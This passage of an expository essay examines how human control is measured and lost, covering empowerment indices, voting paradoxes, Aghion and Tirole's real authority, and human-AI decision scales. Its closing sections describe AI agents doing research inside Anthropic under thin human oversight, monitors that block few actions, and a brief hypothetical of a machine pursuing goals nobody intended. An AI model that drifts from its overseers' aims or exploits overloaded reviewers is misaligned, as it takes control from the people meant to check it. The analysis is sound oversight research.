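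Many projects now use a later version of the index. IFPRI's *Pro-WEAI Glossary* (2023) groups its 10 indicators into intrinsic, instrumental and collective agency. These roughly mean a person's inner confidence and values, her power to act, and her power to act with others. The indicators have equal weight, and a person counts as empowered if she has adequate control on at least 8 of them.

*The association between women's empowerment in agriculture and child stunting in Malawi* (Nchanji, Kamunye and colleagues, 2026) applied this version to 847 mothers in three districts. Among mothers without a stunted child (one much too short for their age), 72.8% were disempowered, with an intensity of 0.416. Among mothers of stunted children, a smaller share were disempowered (70.3%), but the intensity was higher (0.438). These differences nearly cancel out, giving an index of about 0.30 for mothers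 without a stunted child and 0.31 for the others. Among men, 37–38% were disempowered, with an intensity of 0.36, giving an index of about 0.13 or 0.14.

Nearly 90% of the mothers had adequate ownership of land or other assets, but only 20% had an adequate workload. The study selected about half its households because they had a stunted child, so its headcounts are not estimates for Malawi as a whole. We also can't safely compare headcounts between versions of the index. *Measuring women’s empowerment in aquaculture in northwestern Bangladesh* found that 67% of women and 52% of men were disempowered, but it required a score of 0.75 to count someone as empowered, while the Malawi study required 0.8.

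To see how control changes over time, researchers have to return to the same people. *Empowering Women in Agriculture* (Ahmed, Bakhtiar and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey representative of rural Bangladesh that interviewed 6,500 households in 2011–12 and returned to them in 2015 and 2018–19. CGIAR's *How Bangladesh Became a Test Case for Women's Empowerment* (2022) reports that fewer than one in four rural women were empowered at the start of the 2010s, and 41% were by 2015. CGIAR, the research network that includes IFPRI, thinks measuring empowerment was a key reason for the rise, but the rise alone doesn't show this because much else changed in rural Bangladesh over those years.

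### Who holds the control that people have lost

These figures don't show where the missing control went. A woman with no say over her household's income may have lost it to her husband, a lender, or a crop price that nobody in particular set. We therefore need to separate the human share from the spread. The human share is how much of the control belongs to people rather than non-human systems, and the spread is how evenly people divide that share.

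If a dictator personally decides everything in a country of a million people, the human share is 100%. In another country of the same size, a million people with equal votes decide 60% of matters by referendum, and markets and machines decide the other 40%. The human share there is only 60%, but hardly anyone would conclude that its people have less control over their lives than the dictator's subjects do.

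The effective number of controllers measures the spread. If sᵢ is person i's share of the control that people hold, and all these shares add up to 1, the number is

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ².

If each matter is settled by a single person, the sum of squares is the probability that the same person settles two matters picked at random. With a dictator, this probability is 1, so N is 1. With a million equal shares, it is one in a million, so N is 1,000,000. If one person holds half the control and fifty others hold 1% each, N is only about 3.9, although 51 people have some control. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament, so that tiny parties add little to the count.

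It is better to report the human share of control separately from its spread among people, because including the non-human systems in the formula would mix up the two quantities. If we treated those systems as one more controller with a 40% share, the country of a million equals would have an effective number of about 6, which would wrongly suggest that a small committee ruled it.

| Who decides | Human share | Effective number of controllers | Disempowerment index |
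|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator decides everything | 1 | 1 | almost 1 |
| A dictator decides 60% of matters, non-human systems the rest | 0.6 | 1 | almost 1 |
| A million equals decide everything | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A million equals decide 60% of matters, non-human systems the rest | 0.6 | 1,000,000 | 0.4 |

In the last column, a person with an equal vote on a matter counts as having adequate control over it, no matter how rarely that vote would change the result. If the dictator hands 40% of matters to machines, the human share falls from 1 to 0.6, but nothing changes for the other 999,999 people. Someone who wanted to keep decisions with humans, and looked only at the human share, would choose the dictator who decides everything over the million equals who decide 60%.

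An equal spread of control can mislead too. The second part of the agriculture index, which carries a tenth of the weight, compares the woman and the man in each household. A household has parity if the woman is empowered or if her score is at least as good as the man's. A couple who both lost control of everything would have parity. In the Bangladesh pilot, about 60% of women living with a man had parity, although only 39% of all the women were empowered. So some women had parity only because they scored at least as well as a man who also had too little control.

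### One person's gain need not be another's loss

One person's gain in control need not be another's loss, because the total can change. Describing control in shares can obscure this. In Ana's five-member committee, the sum of the members' decisiveness depends on the voting rule, even when the members and motions stay the same. Suppose each member votes by coin toss. Under majority voting, each has a 0.375 chance of being decisive, so the total is 1.875. If one member decides alone, the total is 1. If every motion needs unanimous support, a member is decisive only when the other four all vote in favour, a 1 in 16 chance, so the total is about 0.31.

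The machine's gains didn't match the people's losses either. Its third vote raised its decisiveness by 0.25 but lowered the combined decisiveness of the three people who still had votes by 0.75. We can use shares to describe who holds control under a particular arrangement, but not to work out how much one party gains when another loses.

In the household survey, two people can both have adequate control over the same decision. If a couple decide together what to plant, both can count as having input. If the wife handles the money because her husband isn't interested, Alkire and colleagues still count both as having adequate control, provided he feels he could have a say if he wanted one. His position resembles Pettit's virtual control if he is right about having that option.

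An experiment in Bangladesh offers better evidence that both sides can gain. Between 2016 and 2018, Ahmed's team at IFPRI tested different combinations of training in farming, nutrition and relations between the sexes in randomly assigned villages. Husbands and wives attended together. The team reported that empowerment rose among both women and men, and that more households reached parity.

This makes it hard to claim that empowering women must disempower men, at least as this index defines the terms. It doesn't prove that the total amount of control grew, because the index ignores control above the adequacy cut-offs. A husband who used to decide everything could give up a good deal of control and still count as having enough.

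Some control is close to a fixed sum. If a brother and sister share one water pump and each has a field to irrigate this afternoon, more say for him means less for her. The same is true of power over a person. If a husband alone decides whether his wife can leave the house, she can't decide it for herself. But not all control works this way, so a machine's growing influence doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost exactly as much.

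### Asking people how much control they feel

Few surveys ask in such detail who decided about a loan or a field. The World Values Survey, conducted in many countries, has a single question about control over one's life. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog, gives the wording. Interviewers explain that some people feel they have completely free choice and control over their lives, while others feel that nothing they do has a real effect on what happens to them. Respondents then rate the "freedom of choice and control you have over the way your life turns out" from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal).

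The latest completed wave is the seventh, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and received its final update in April 2024. Together with its partner, the European Values Study, it covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, the eighth wave began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026.

Answers can differ widely even within a country. In Iraq in 2018, 1,200 people gave answers ranging from 1 to 10, according to the *World Values Survey* (2023) entry in IHSN's catalogue of household surveys. To compare countries, *Exploring the Problem Space* uses the share of people who answered 8, 9 or 10. This is another cut-off, and it can reverse the ranking that averages would give. A country where everyone answers 7 has a share of zero, while a country where half answer 10 and half answer 1 has a share of 50%, even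 though its average is lower, at 5.5.

Feeling in control matters in its own right. In a 2008 analysis of almost 268,000 people in 74 countries, listed in the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, people who reported more freedom and control tended to be more satisfied with their lives. Control may make people more satisfied, or contented people may give higher ratings to everything. Either way, these ratings are a poor measure of what people can actually change.

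People can get used to having little. In the pilots in Bangladesh and Guatemala, women were more satisfied than men with their leisure time. Alkire and colleagues suspect that some women had adjusted their wishes to what seemed possible, and note that a woman's satisfaction might fall if she started comparing herself with others, even if her free time stayed the same. Similarly, a survey of how much control people feel they have could show a decline when people start to notice how little they have always had.

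The team also asked pilot respondents whether people like them could change things in their community. In Bangladesh, 62.7% of women gave an answer that counted as adequate, compared with 19.7% of men. In Guatemala and Uganda, men scored higher. The team found these results inconsistent and dropped the question. That may have been right, but if researchers discard answers that surprise them, the index will tend to confirm what they already believed about who has control.

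People can also be confident in their abilities without getting the results they want. In Malawi, 56.4% of mothers with a stunted child had adequate self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to get things done, compared with 50.4% of the other mothers. The difference is small and statistically weak. Nchanji and colleagues suggest that mothers may have become more confident by seeking care for a child who wasn't growing. These mothers' confidence isn't evidence that they controlled what mattered most to them.

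Questions about who decides also have weaknesses. When the pilots asked husbands and wives about the same decisions, their answers matched exactly in 43% of cases and directly contradicted each other in 28%, for instance when both claimed to have decided alone. Researchers at IFPRI and its partners now treat the sense of control as one dimension of women's agency, separate from control over assets and from setting goals and making decisions. That seems sensible, because each kind of question can help reveal errors in the answers to the others.

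Ana, who gets what she wants nine times out of ten, would probably answer 9 if asked how much control she had over her committee. Slow losses are especially hard to detect with this kind of question because people adapt to them. If the machine took over one seat every ten years, each new member would join a committee on which people had a little less control than before, and might rate that control as highly as the last member did.

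## Control already held by states, markets and companies

Ana's committee lost control to a machine. Even without a machine, a committee can reach a decision that none of its members chose. Suppose the benefit claimant appeals to a panel of three. Under the statute, she is entitled to the money if and only if her income was below the ceiling and she lived at the address on her form. The panel members disagree about the facts.

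| Panel member | Income below the ceiling? | Lived at the address? | Entitled to the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has reasoned correctly, but the majority's answers contradict the statute. The panel finds by two votes to one that the claimant met each condition, and by two votes to one that she isn't entitled to the money. She gets paid if the panel votes on each condition and then applies the statute, but not if it votes directly on her claim.

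Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma. It isn't especially rare. A member can hold any of four combinations of views on the two conditions. If all four are equally likely and members decide independently, the contradiction arises in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. In a very large panel, it would arise about a quarter of the time.

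With a third condition, a panel can reach a decision that every member thinks is wrong. Suppose the claimant must also have applied on time, and each of the three members rejects a different condition and accepts the other two. All three would refuse her claim, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so a panel that votes on the conditions has to pay her.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. No rule can accept any consistent views the members hold, count the members equally, treat every question the same way, and always produce complete and consistent answers. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) compares this result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about preferences. Arrow showed that the cycles majority voting can produce over three or more options are one case of a general problem, but his theorem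 doesn't apply straightforwardly to connected yes-or-no judgments.

List and Pettit base a theory of group agency on this. A court has to respect its precedents and a company has to honour its contracts, so each must sometimes act on earlier judgments even if its members now think otherwise. We can't always work out such a group's position on a question from its members' views on that question alone. List and Pettit therefore treat the group as an agent in its own right, though they don't believe it has a mind separate from its members. Its decisions still depend entirely on its members' views across all the questions and on the procedure that combines them.

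Others dispute that the dilemma supports the existence of group agents. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports what it describes as a first empirical test and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that we expect more consistency from individuals than majority voting can deliver, which bears on how to design institutions but tells us little about what groups are.

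We can ask who controlled the claimant's money without settling that dispute. Whoever decided that the panel would vote on the conditions affected the result as much as any member did, and may have been a clerk who never read the file. In the first case, the second member helped to produce a result she opposed by answering honestly. She could have got the refusal she thought right by pretending to doubt the claimant's income.

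### Organisations in court and in the newspaper

Most people affected by an organisation's decisions never sit on its panels. The sociologist James Coleman examines their position in *The Asymmetric Society* (1982). He calls governments, business corporations, trade unions and associations "corporate actors", and human beings "natural persons". Corporate actors get their rights from natural persons, who hand over savings, labour or the right to make some decisions because they expect to gain. The organisation then has its own resources and rights, which it keeps when the people who supplied them leave or die.

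In his view, this has made ordinary dealings unequal. A tenant who rents from a company with 10,000 flats may lose her home in a dispute, while the company loses a ten-thousandth of its rent. The company also writes the lease, knows what other tenants pay, and has more experience of disputes. Two neighbours who disagree about a fence are much more evenly matched. As more of a person's dealings are with organisations, she is more often the weaker party, even if no single organisation has become more powerful.

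Coleman supported this with two data series running from the nineteenth century to the early 1970s. One covers the parties in cases before the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, and the other covers who appears on the front page of the New York Times. In both, the share of natural persons falls and the share of corporate actors rises.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that parties who go to court repeatedly have lasting advantages over those who go once. For example, they can keep lawyers on the payroll and settle cases that might set a bad precedent. He returned to the subject in a 2005 lecture, which SUNY Buffalo Law School's *Planet of the APs* describes as a provocative assessment of the power of "artificial persons" in the courts.

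These counts show who takes part in public life, but they are weaker evidence than they seem of who controls it. If a union sues on behalf of a thousand members who could not afford to sue alone, the corporate share of court cases rises, and so does the members' control over their working conditions. An organisation may also appear on the front page because voters are about to break it up. Coleman's figures are consistent with a loss of control by natural persons, but they would look much the same if people had learned to act through organisations.

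### The state as an artificial agent

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that for hundreds of years people have been building artificial versions of themselves with superhuman powers, in the form of modern states and corporations. People came to depend on these long before anyone built a computer.

Runciman's comparison of governments with robots starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 compared the state to a watch, an object with moving parts that people have put together for a purpose. Hobbes did not think the state was intelligent. He thought groups were usually more foolish than their members, and he had the religious wars of his century as evidence. His state was supposed to work even if the monarch was an idiot, because its parts would still move together. On this reading the state, though made of people, is an artificial agent, something that can act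 in the world whether or not it can think. A thermostat also acts without thinking, but a state has far more power, including the power to raise an army.

Runciman believes modern states and corporations differ from ancient Rome chiefly because people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, yet similar institutions have made both prosperous. He thinks a design that works regardless of who operates it is like a machine in the way that matters. So replacing the people in charge may change less than the voters or shareholders who replaced them hoped.

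In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023), an interview with the journalist Helen Lewis, Runciman applies this to the AI company OpenAI, whose board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was the best-known person in the industry, but a majority of the six-person board was enough to remove him. Runciman concludes that the internal structure of such a company matters as much as its algorithms or the intelligence of its staff. But Altman was back within days, after most of the employees threatened to leave, so formal structure wasn't the only thing that mattered.

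Runciman accepts part of Carlsmith's case for counting nations and corporations as human. He says states and corporations have not entirely escaped their human origins, but he worries that thinking machines may help them do so. He also believes that having human parts doesn't guarantee human control. If a president orders a nuclear strike, the missiles fly because officials and engineers spent decades building a system that would carry out the order, and that system stays in place even if one reckless president is removed.

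He doesn't want people to take back all control, either. In the Lewis and Runciman interview he calls personal politics inefficient, corrupt and dangerous, and sees huge advantages in large political and corporate structures that no individual can capture. This bears on Pettit's worry about masters who may interfere at will, because a claimant who depends on a rule-bound agency has less to fear from one official's moods. But if the rules treat her badly, there may be nobody she can persuade to make an exception.

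The weakest part of Runciman's account is the suggestion, in his book's subtitle, that people gave their control away, because many never had the choice. Runciman himself likens the migrant workers who built Qatar's World Cup stadiums to building materials, because their employers used their combined strength and gave them no part in the decisions. Saying that "we" ceded control to states and companies groups the people who designed those institutions with workers who had no say in them.

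### Is the average person already powerless?

Some people who write about AI argue that a further transfer of control to AI might take little from most people, because states and companies already settle so much. They point to how little an ordinary person controls now. If a woman with an average job leaves it, somebody much like her will replace her. Her shopping doesn't move prices, and she can't influence the causes of recessions, which nobody fully understands. Her vote almost never decides anything, and a politician she did help to elect may ignore her afterwards. She also had no say in whether smartphones were introduced.

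On this view, even powerful people control only a small part of the world. A technology billionaire can steer an industry but not the culture around it, and a senator who can amend a law has little influence over the birth rate. Near-total disempowerment has been the usual human condition, and most people are reasonably content in it. If so, it is unclear why the woman should care whether the bankers and officials who affect her life are people or machines.

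Most of these claims about one person's lack of influence are right, but they don't show that people together have no influence. Suppose the army had cancelled the 2008 US presidential election and chosen the president itself. An average voter's chance of deciding the result would have fallen from the 1 in 60 million that Gelman and colleagues estimated to zero. That change is too small to notice in any index of individual control, but more than 100 million voters would together have lost the ability to remove a government.

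The claim that her shopping has no effect is also too strong. If a shop orders bread in batches of fifty and she stops buying a loaf, the shop will usually order as many batches as before. But about one time in fifty, her loaf would have triggered another batch, and the shop orders fifty fewer. On average, her choice changes the order by one loaf. If a tenth of the customers stop buying bread, the shop will sell about a tenth less, which could not happen if each of them had no influence.

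People don't necessarily control what they could change by acting together. Voters have a procedure for turning separate choices into a joint decision, but shoppers who would all prefer phones that last ten years have none, and each can choose only among the phones on sale. Two governments in an arms race may both want to stop and still be unable to, since each loses if it stops alone. In such cases the group's control depends on whether its members can find one another, agree and trust the agreement. A strike fund or a treaty with inspections can increase that control without changing what anyone wants.

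The woman may therefore have almost no control as an individual. She may have a good deal through the groups she belongs to, but only if governments respond to them.

### Whose preferences does policy follow?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, tested whose preferences predict national policy in the United States. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked the public whether it favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than 90% of the population, and built an index of where powerful interest groups stood. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

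The table gives their main estimates. Each figure is roughly how much the probability of the change rises as support goes from its lowest level to its highest.

| Whose support | Considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| People with middle incomes | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| People with high incomes | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Middle-income people seem to have plenty of influence when their preferences are considered alone, but that influence nearly disappears once the model controls for the preferences of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. Gilens and Page conclude that average Americans often get the policies they want, but mainly because richer people want them too. In Barry's terms they are lucky, as Senator Hoey may have been.

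The estimate of 0.03 is less reliable than it looks. In a 2015 re-examination, Omar Bashir points out that the preferences of the two income groups are closely correlated (at 0.78), which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. When he simulated a middle group with real influence, the method badly underestimated that influence. The full model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a policy passes.

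Peter Enns makes a different objection. Richer and poorer people may support a policy to different degrees, but they tend to rank policies in much the same order. A government that followed only the rich would then do much of what middle-income people want. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of rich and middle-income people were on the same side of 1,594 of 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%.

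Gilens replied to Enns that this is "democracy by coincidence", which gives the middle no protection when its interests diverge from those of the rich. His earlier work offers some support. On questions where the two groups' support differed by at least ten percentage points, he found that a policy's chances rose with support among the rich but hardly at all with support in the middle. The count by Branham and colleagues includes many cases where the groups barely differed, because they treat 51% support in one group and 49% in the other as disagreement.

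The critics have shown that we can't take 0.03 as a measurement of how much average Americans control, but not that the true figure is large. A near-even split of wins could mean that both groups have equal influence, or that neither has much and other forces, such as interest groups or inertia, decide the outcome. Ordinary people's success is fairly well established, but their decisiveness as a group remains uncertain.

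Inertia deserves more attention than it got in the argument about how much the rich influence policy. Gilens and Page found that even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. Some of this inertia is deliberate, because the US constitution gives several bodies the power to block a law. That protects minorities from majorities, but it also makes existing arrangements hard to change even when nearly everyone wants to change them.

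### Does AI continue an older trend?

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity can no longer meaningfully influence the condition and direction of civilisation. In a comment on the forum LessWrong in the summer of 2025, David Manheim replied that talk of losing control assumes that we have it now, and that nobody had spelled out how much we have.

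In the extreme version of human control, whatever humanity unanimously chooses will happen. In a weaker version, a majority of a country's citizens can get what they want, for example that a particular company turn off a data centre and stop running an AI model. Manheim thinks even the weaker version doesn't hold in liberal democracies today, because laws and procedures prevent even a large majority from getting such a thing done reliably, let alone quickly. He also wrote that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power, and that so far this has had little to do with AI.

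A large majority who cared enough could probably get a simple and popular law passed within a few years by electing legislators who shared their view. This is less likely if the majority leaves out the people with money and connections, and the 43% figure suggests that even very popular changes often fail. Manheim's test is useful because it lets us measure collective control by how large a group would have to be to get its way, and how long it would take.

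David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment, disagreed with Manheim about the history. He thought AI had already mattered over the previous couple of years, and for longer if we include older technologies for processing information and modelling people "that help turn money into influence". He later gave algorithmic trading and marketing as possible examples. Manheim replied that by this definition the trend was at most a couple of decades old, unless Krueger meant technology in general. Krueger roughly agreed and said it was somewhat subjective.

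Krueger counts himself among those who see AI as continuing a historical trend. He says his colleague David Duvenaud would instead stress that things change once people become redundant, because institutions have so far needed people to run them.

If AI only continues the trend, control should keep shifting at roughly its old pace, and the old remedies, such as competition law and trade unions, should work about as well as before. If redundancy is the turning point, those remedies could fail suddenly, since a strike has no force when the employer doesn't need the strikers. Coleman's series don't show which view is right, because they end half a century too early and cover organisations that could do nothing without staff.

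### Compared with when?

Suppose, with invented figures, that human choices could affect 20 of the matters important to a farm worker in 1650, and that she decided 8 of them herself. Human choices can affect 100 of the matters important to her descendant today, who decides 20 of them herself. The descendant decides a smaller share, 20% rather than 40%, but more than twice as many matters. Coleman could correctly cite the first comparison, and a defender of modern institutions the second.

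The gains are real, even if nobody can measure them this precisely. Runciman notes that life expectancy has more than doubled, and that education and leisure, once limited to an elite, are now widely available. He adds that these gains are not necessarily shared fairly, and that people disagree about what caused them. Medicine is the clearest case of added control. If a vaccine cuts a child's risk of dying from a disease from 10% to almost nothing, a mother who can choose it has an effect of about 0.1 on whether her child dies of that disease. Without the vaccine, her choices might have made no difference.

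Law and wealth also give people more control. A servant gains control over her own body when a court will punish her master for beating her, and a worker with six months' savings can leave a job that a poorer worker has to keep. But these choices now depend on courts, clinics and banks. The mother has more control than her ancestor but also depends on more organisations that she can't direct, since she can choose the vaccine only if a company makes it and a health service stocks it.

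A gain can count as a loss when it is measured against an imagined baseline. Suppose human choices came to affect 80 more matters and the descendant could have had a say in 40 of them. She gained a say in only 12, which is 28 fewer than she might have had. Someone who judges AI by this standard may report a loss of control even if every person alive can do more than before, while someone who compares the same future with 1650 will report a gain. Both need to state their baseline, because no new fact about AI would settle their disagreement.

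The kind of affairs we include matters as much as the date. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that personal autonomy means being in charge of one's own affairs, not the whole world's. The case that the average person is already powerless relies heavily on the whole world's affairs, such as prices, recessions and the direction of technology, which she has never controlled. In many countries, though, she decides whom to marry, whether to pray, when to leave a job and who enters her home, which her ancestor in 1650 often could not do. She would lose a great deal if a machine took over those decisions.

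## How machines come to decide while people keep the right to decide

A machine can come to settle decisions without anyone giving up the right to make them. Suppose the agency's program, which used to pick out files for closer checks, now recommends whether to approve each claim. The caseworker still officially decides, because she can reject the recommendation. But she has ten minutes per file and can't check most of the information the program used. If she nearly always accepts, a small change to the program will alter far more decisions than replacing her would.

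Economists modelled this problem long before it involved computers. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's directors. The top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives in turn often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. A president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

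### Approving what one can't check

In the model, a principal (a manager, say) has the formal right to choose one of several projects, or none. An agent, her subordinate, can propose one. At first all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither person would pick one without knowing more. Each of them investigates and learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e.

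If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E)e.

Suppose e is 0.9, and the principal becomes so busy that E falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

| What happens | Probability when E = 0.8 | Probability when E = 0.2 |
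|---|---|---|
| The principal picks her favourite | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The principal approves the agent's favourite | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Neither is informed and nothing is done | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The agent's real authority has quadrupled, although the rules have not changed. The principal can still overrule him at any time, but she rarely knows enough to want to.

She may not notice much difference in the results. If the agent's favourite is worth 90% as much to her as her own, her expected payoff falls from about 96% of the best possible to about 85%, not counting the effort she saves. If it is worth only half as much, her payoff falls from 89% to 56%. Like Ana on her committee, a principal whose adviser mostly shares her aims can lose most of her control and still usually get what she wants.

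Besides overload, Aghion and Tirole mention two other causes, which are urgent decisions that leave no time to investigate and arrangements under which several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. They see some benefit in the result, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has little reason to find anything out. In their model, he works harder as she interferes less. The table omits this effect because it holds e fixed, so it understates how much real authority a human subordinate would gain.

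The formal right also becomes less valuable to its holder. Who has the final say matters only when both parties are informed, since otherwise the uninformed one follows the informed one anyway. Both are informed with probability E × e, which falls from 0.72 to 0.18 in the example. A principal who has stopped checking therefore gives up little more by signing away the right, and a reform that does so may look like a minor administrative change.

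An uninformed principal isn't always helpless. Aghion and Tirole point out that their result depends on her preferring any project the agent would propose to no project at all. If some of the projects he favours would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until he gives her verifiable evidence that rules those projects out. A caseworker could likewise insist on seeing which document was missing before she accepts a refusal, but if she is given only a score, she has nothing to verify.

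### When one of the parties is a machine

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that can give the final say to a human employee or an AI system. The machine learns what the options are worth with probability C, which depends on its quality, and then picks the best one for the organisation. The employee learns what they are worth with probability h, which depends on his effort, and then picks the one he likes best. If he has the final say but hasn't learned what the options are worth, he accepts the machine's choice, so the machine decides with probability (1 − h)C.

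A better machine gives the employee less reason to make an effort. In a simple case, he is as happy with the machine's choice as with his own, and each added unit of effort is harder than the last by the same amount. His effort is then h = 1 − C, where C measures how good the machine is, and the machine decides with probability C².

A machine that finds the answer half the time decides 25% of cases, and one that finds it 90% of the time decides 81%. Most of that increase comes from the employee's reduced effort. Athey and colleagues describe him as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". If he had kept trying as hard as before, the better machine would have decided only 45% of cases.

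The organisation can end up worse off as a result. Suppose the employee's own choice is worth 80% as much to the employer as the best choice. In the simple case, the employer gets 0.8 with no machine, 0.65 with a machine of quality 0.5, and 0.89 with one of quality 0.9. An employer with only the mediocre machine is better off without it. Athey and colleagues show that an employer might even prefer what they call an antagonistic AI, one biased towards options the employee dislikes, because the employee will work to avoid having to accept its choices.

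These results follow from assumptions, and nobody has shown that caseworkers behave this way. The employee is assumed to know exactly how good the machine is, whereas real people have to guess and may keep trusting a machine after its advice gets worse. He also reduces his effort because doing so benefits him, while the caseworker with ten minutes may want to check more than she has time for.

The model is most useful for showing that when one person loses real authority, another can gain it. By assumption the machine serves the organisation, so managers gain control over their staff whenever the staff stop checking. The claimant gains nothing from this unless the managers want what she wants. If the machine pursues something that nobody intended, the managers lose control as well, even though they have changed no rule about who decides.

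### Scales for sharing a decision

Engineers have devised scales to try to describe how people and machines share decisions. The best-known scale comes from a 1978 MIT report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, which later writers usually give in a simplified form like this one.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
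| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

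The person has the right to approve or refuse every action up to level 5, and keeps a veto at level 6. Real authority can disappear at much lower levels. At level 3, someone choosing among three flats has no say over a fourth that the computer left out. A doctor with an hour to examine a patient may have more control at level 6 than an overworked colleague has at level 4. Level 7 resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can reverse the action only with great difficulty. The principal will therefore reverse it only when the harm is large enough to justify doing so, and will let smaller errors stand.

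Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would match the level of human control to the risk. Machines could make low-risk routine decisions alone and propose moderate-risk ones, such as what to remove from a website, under human supervision. People would make the final decision in high-risk cases, such as the control of surgical robots. This rule alone guarantees people only formal authority, but Liu and Xu also require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. By this they mean that people must understand how the system reaches its decisions and have effective means of intervening. They acknowledge that the phrase has no universally accepted definition, so two governments can both promise meaningful control and require very different things.

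Other scales are based on the person's part in the work. Yijia Shao and co-authors propose a Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). At H1, an AI system does a task alone, and at H2 it needs only a little human input. H3 is an equal partnership. At H4 the system needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it can't function without a person's continuous involvement. A higher level isn't meant to be better, since few people want to be needed for routine tasks such as filing their expense claims.

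Shao's team asked 1,500 US workers how much human involvement they wanted in tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts how much was needed. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers welcomed automation of 46.1% of the tasks. In 45.2% of the occupations, they most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. On 47.5% of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

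That last figure suggests that many people will lose a role they want to keep if employers automate whatever they can, as competition may push them to. But the experts were judging the AI systems of 2025, so their assessments are probably out of date. The survey also measured involvement, which isn't the same as control. A lawyer might spend all day revising a contract whose main terms the software has already set.

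### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Surveys like this one draw on O*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers O*NET's tasks far too broad for tracking how much of AI research is now automated, and has developed its own scale of automation. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied that scale to its own work. It presents the result in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on oversight and computing power.

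The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

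Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI's work. Ratings that were equally inflated in both months wouldn't explain such a steep rise, but a change in what staff and software record might explain part of it.

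Outsiders can't easily check how much machines decide inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the related question of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access and could publish its highest-level conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

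Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much control the supervisors have, because an engineer who reads every line and one who approves everything both count as supervising. Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of the problem's scale. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about 21,000 (1 in 47,000). Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

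Staff may see much more than this in their ordinary work. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more code. Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, each reviewer will know less about each change she approves unless the company slows the flow of code or finds better ways to check it.

### How often officials say no

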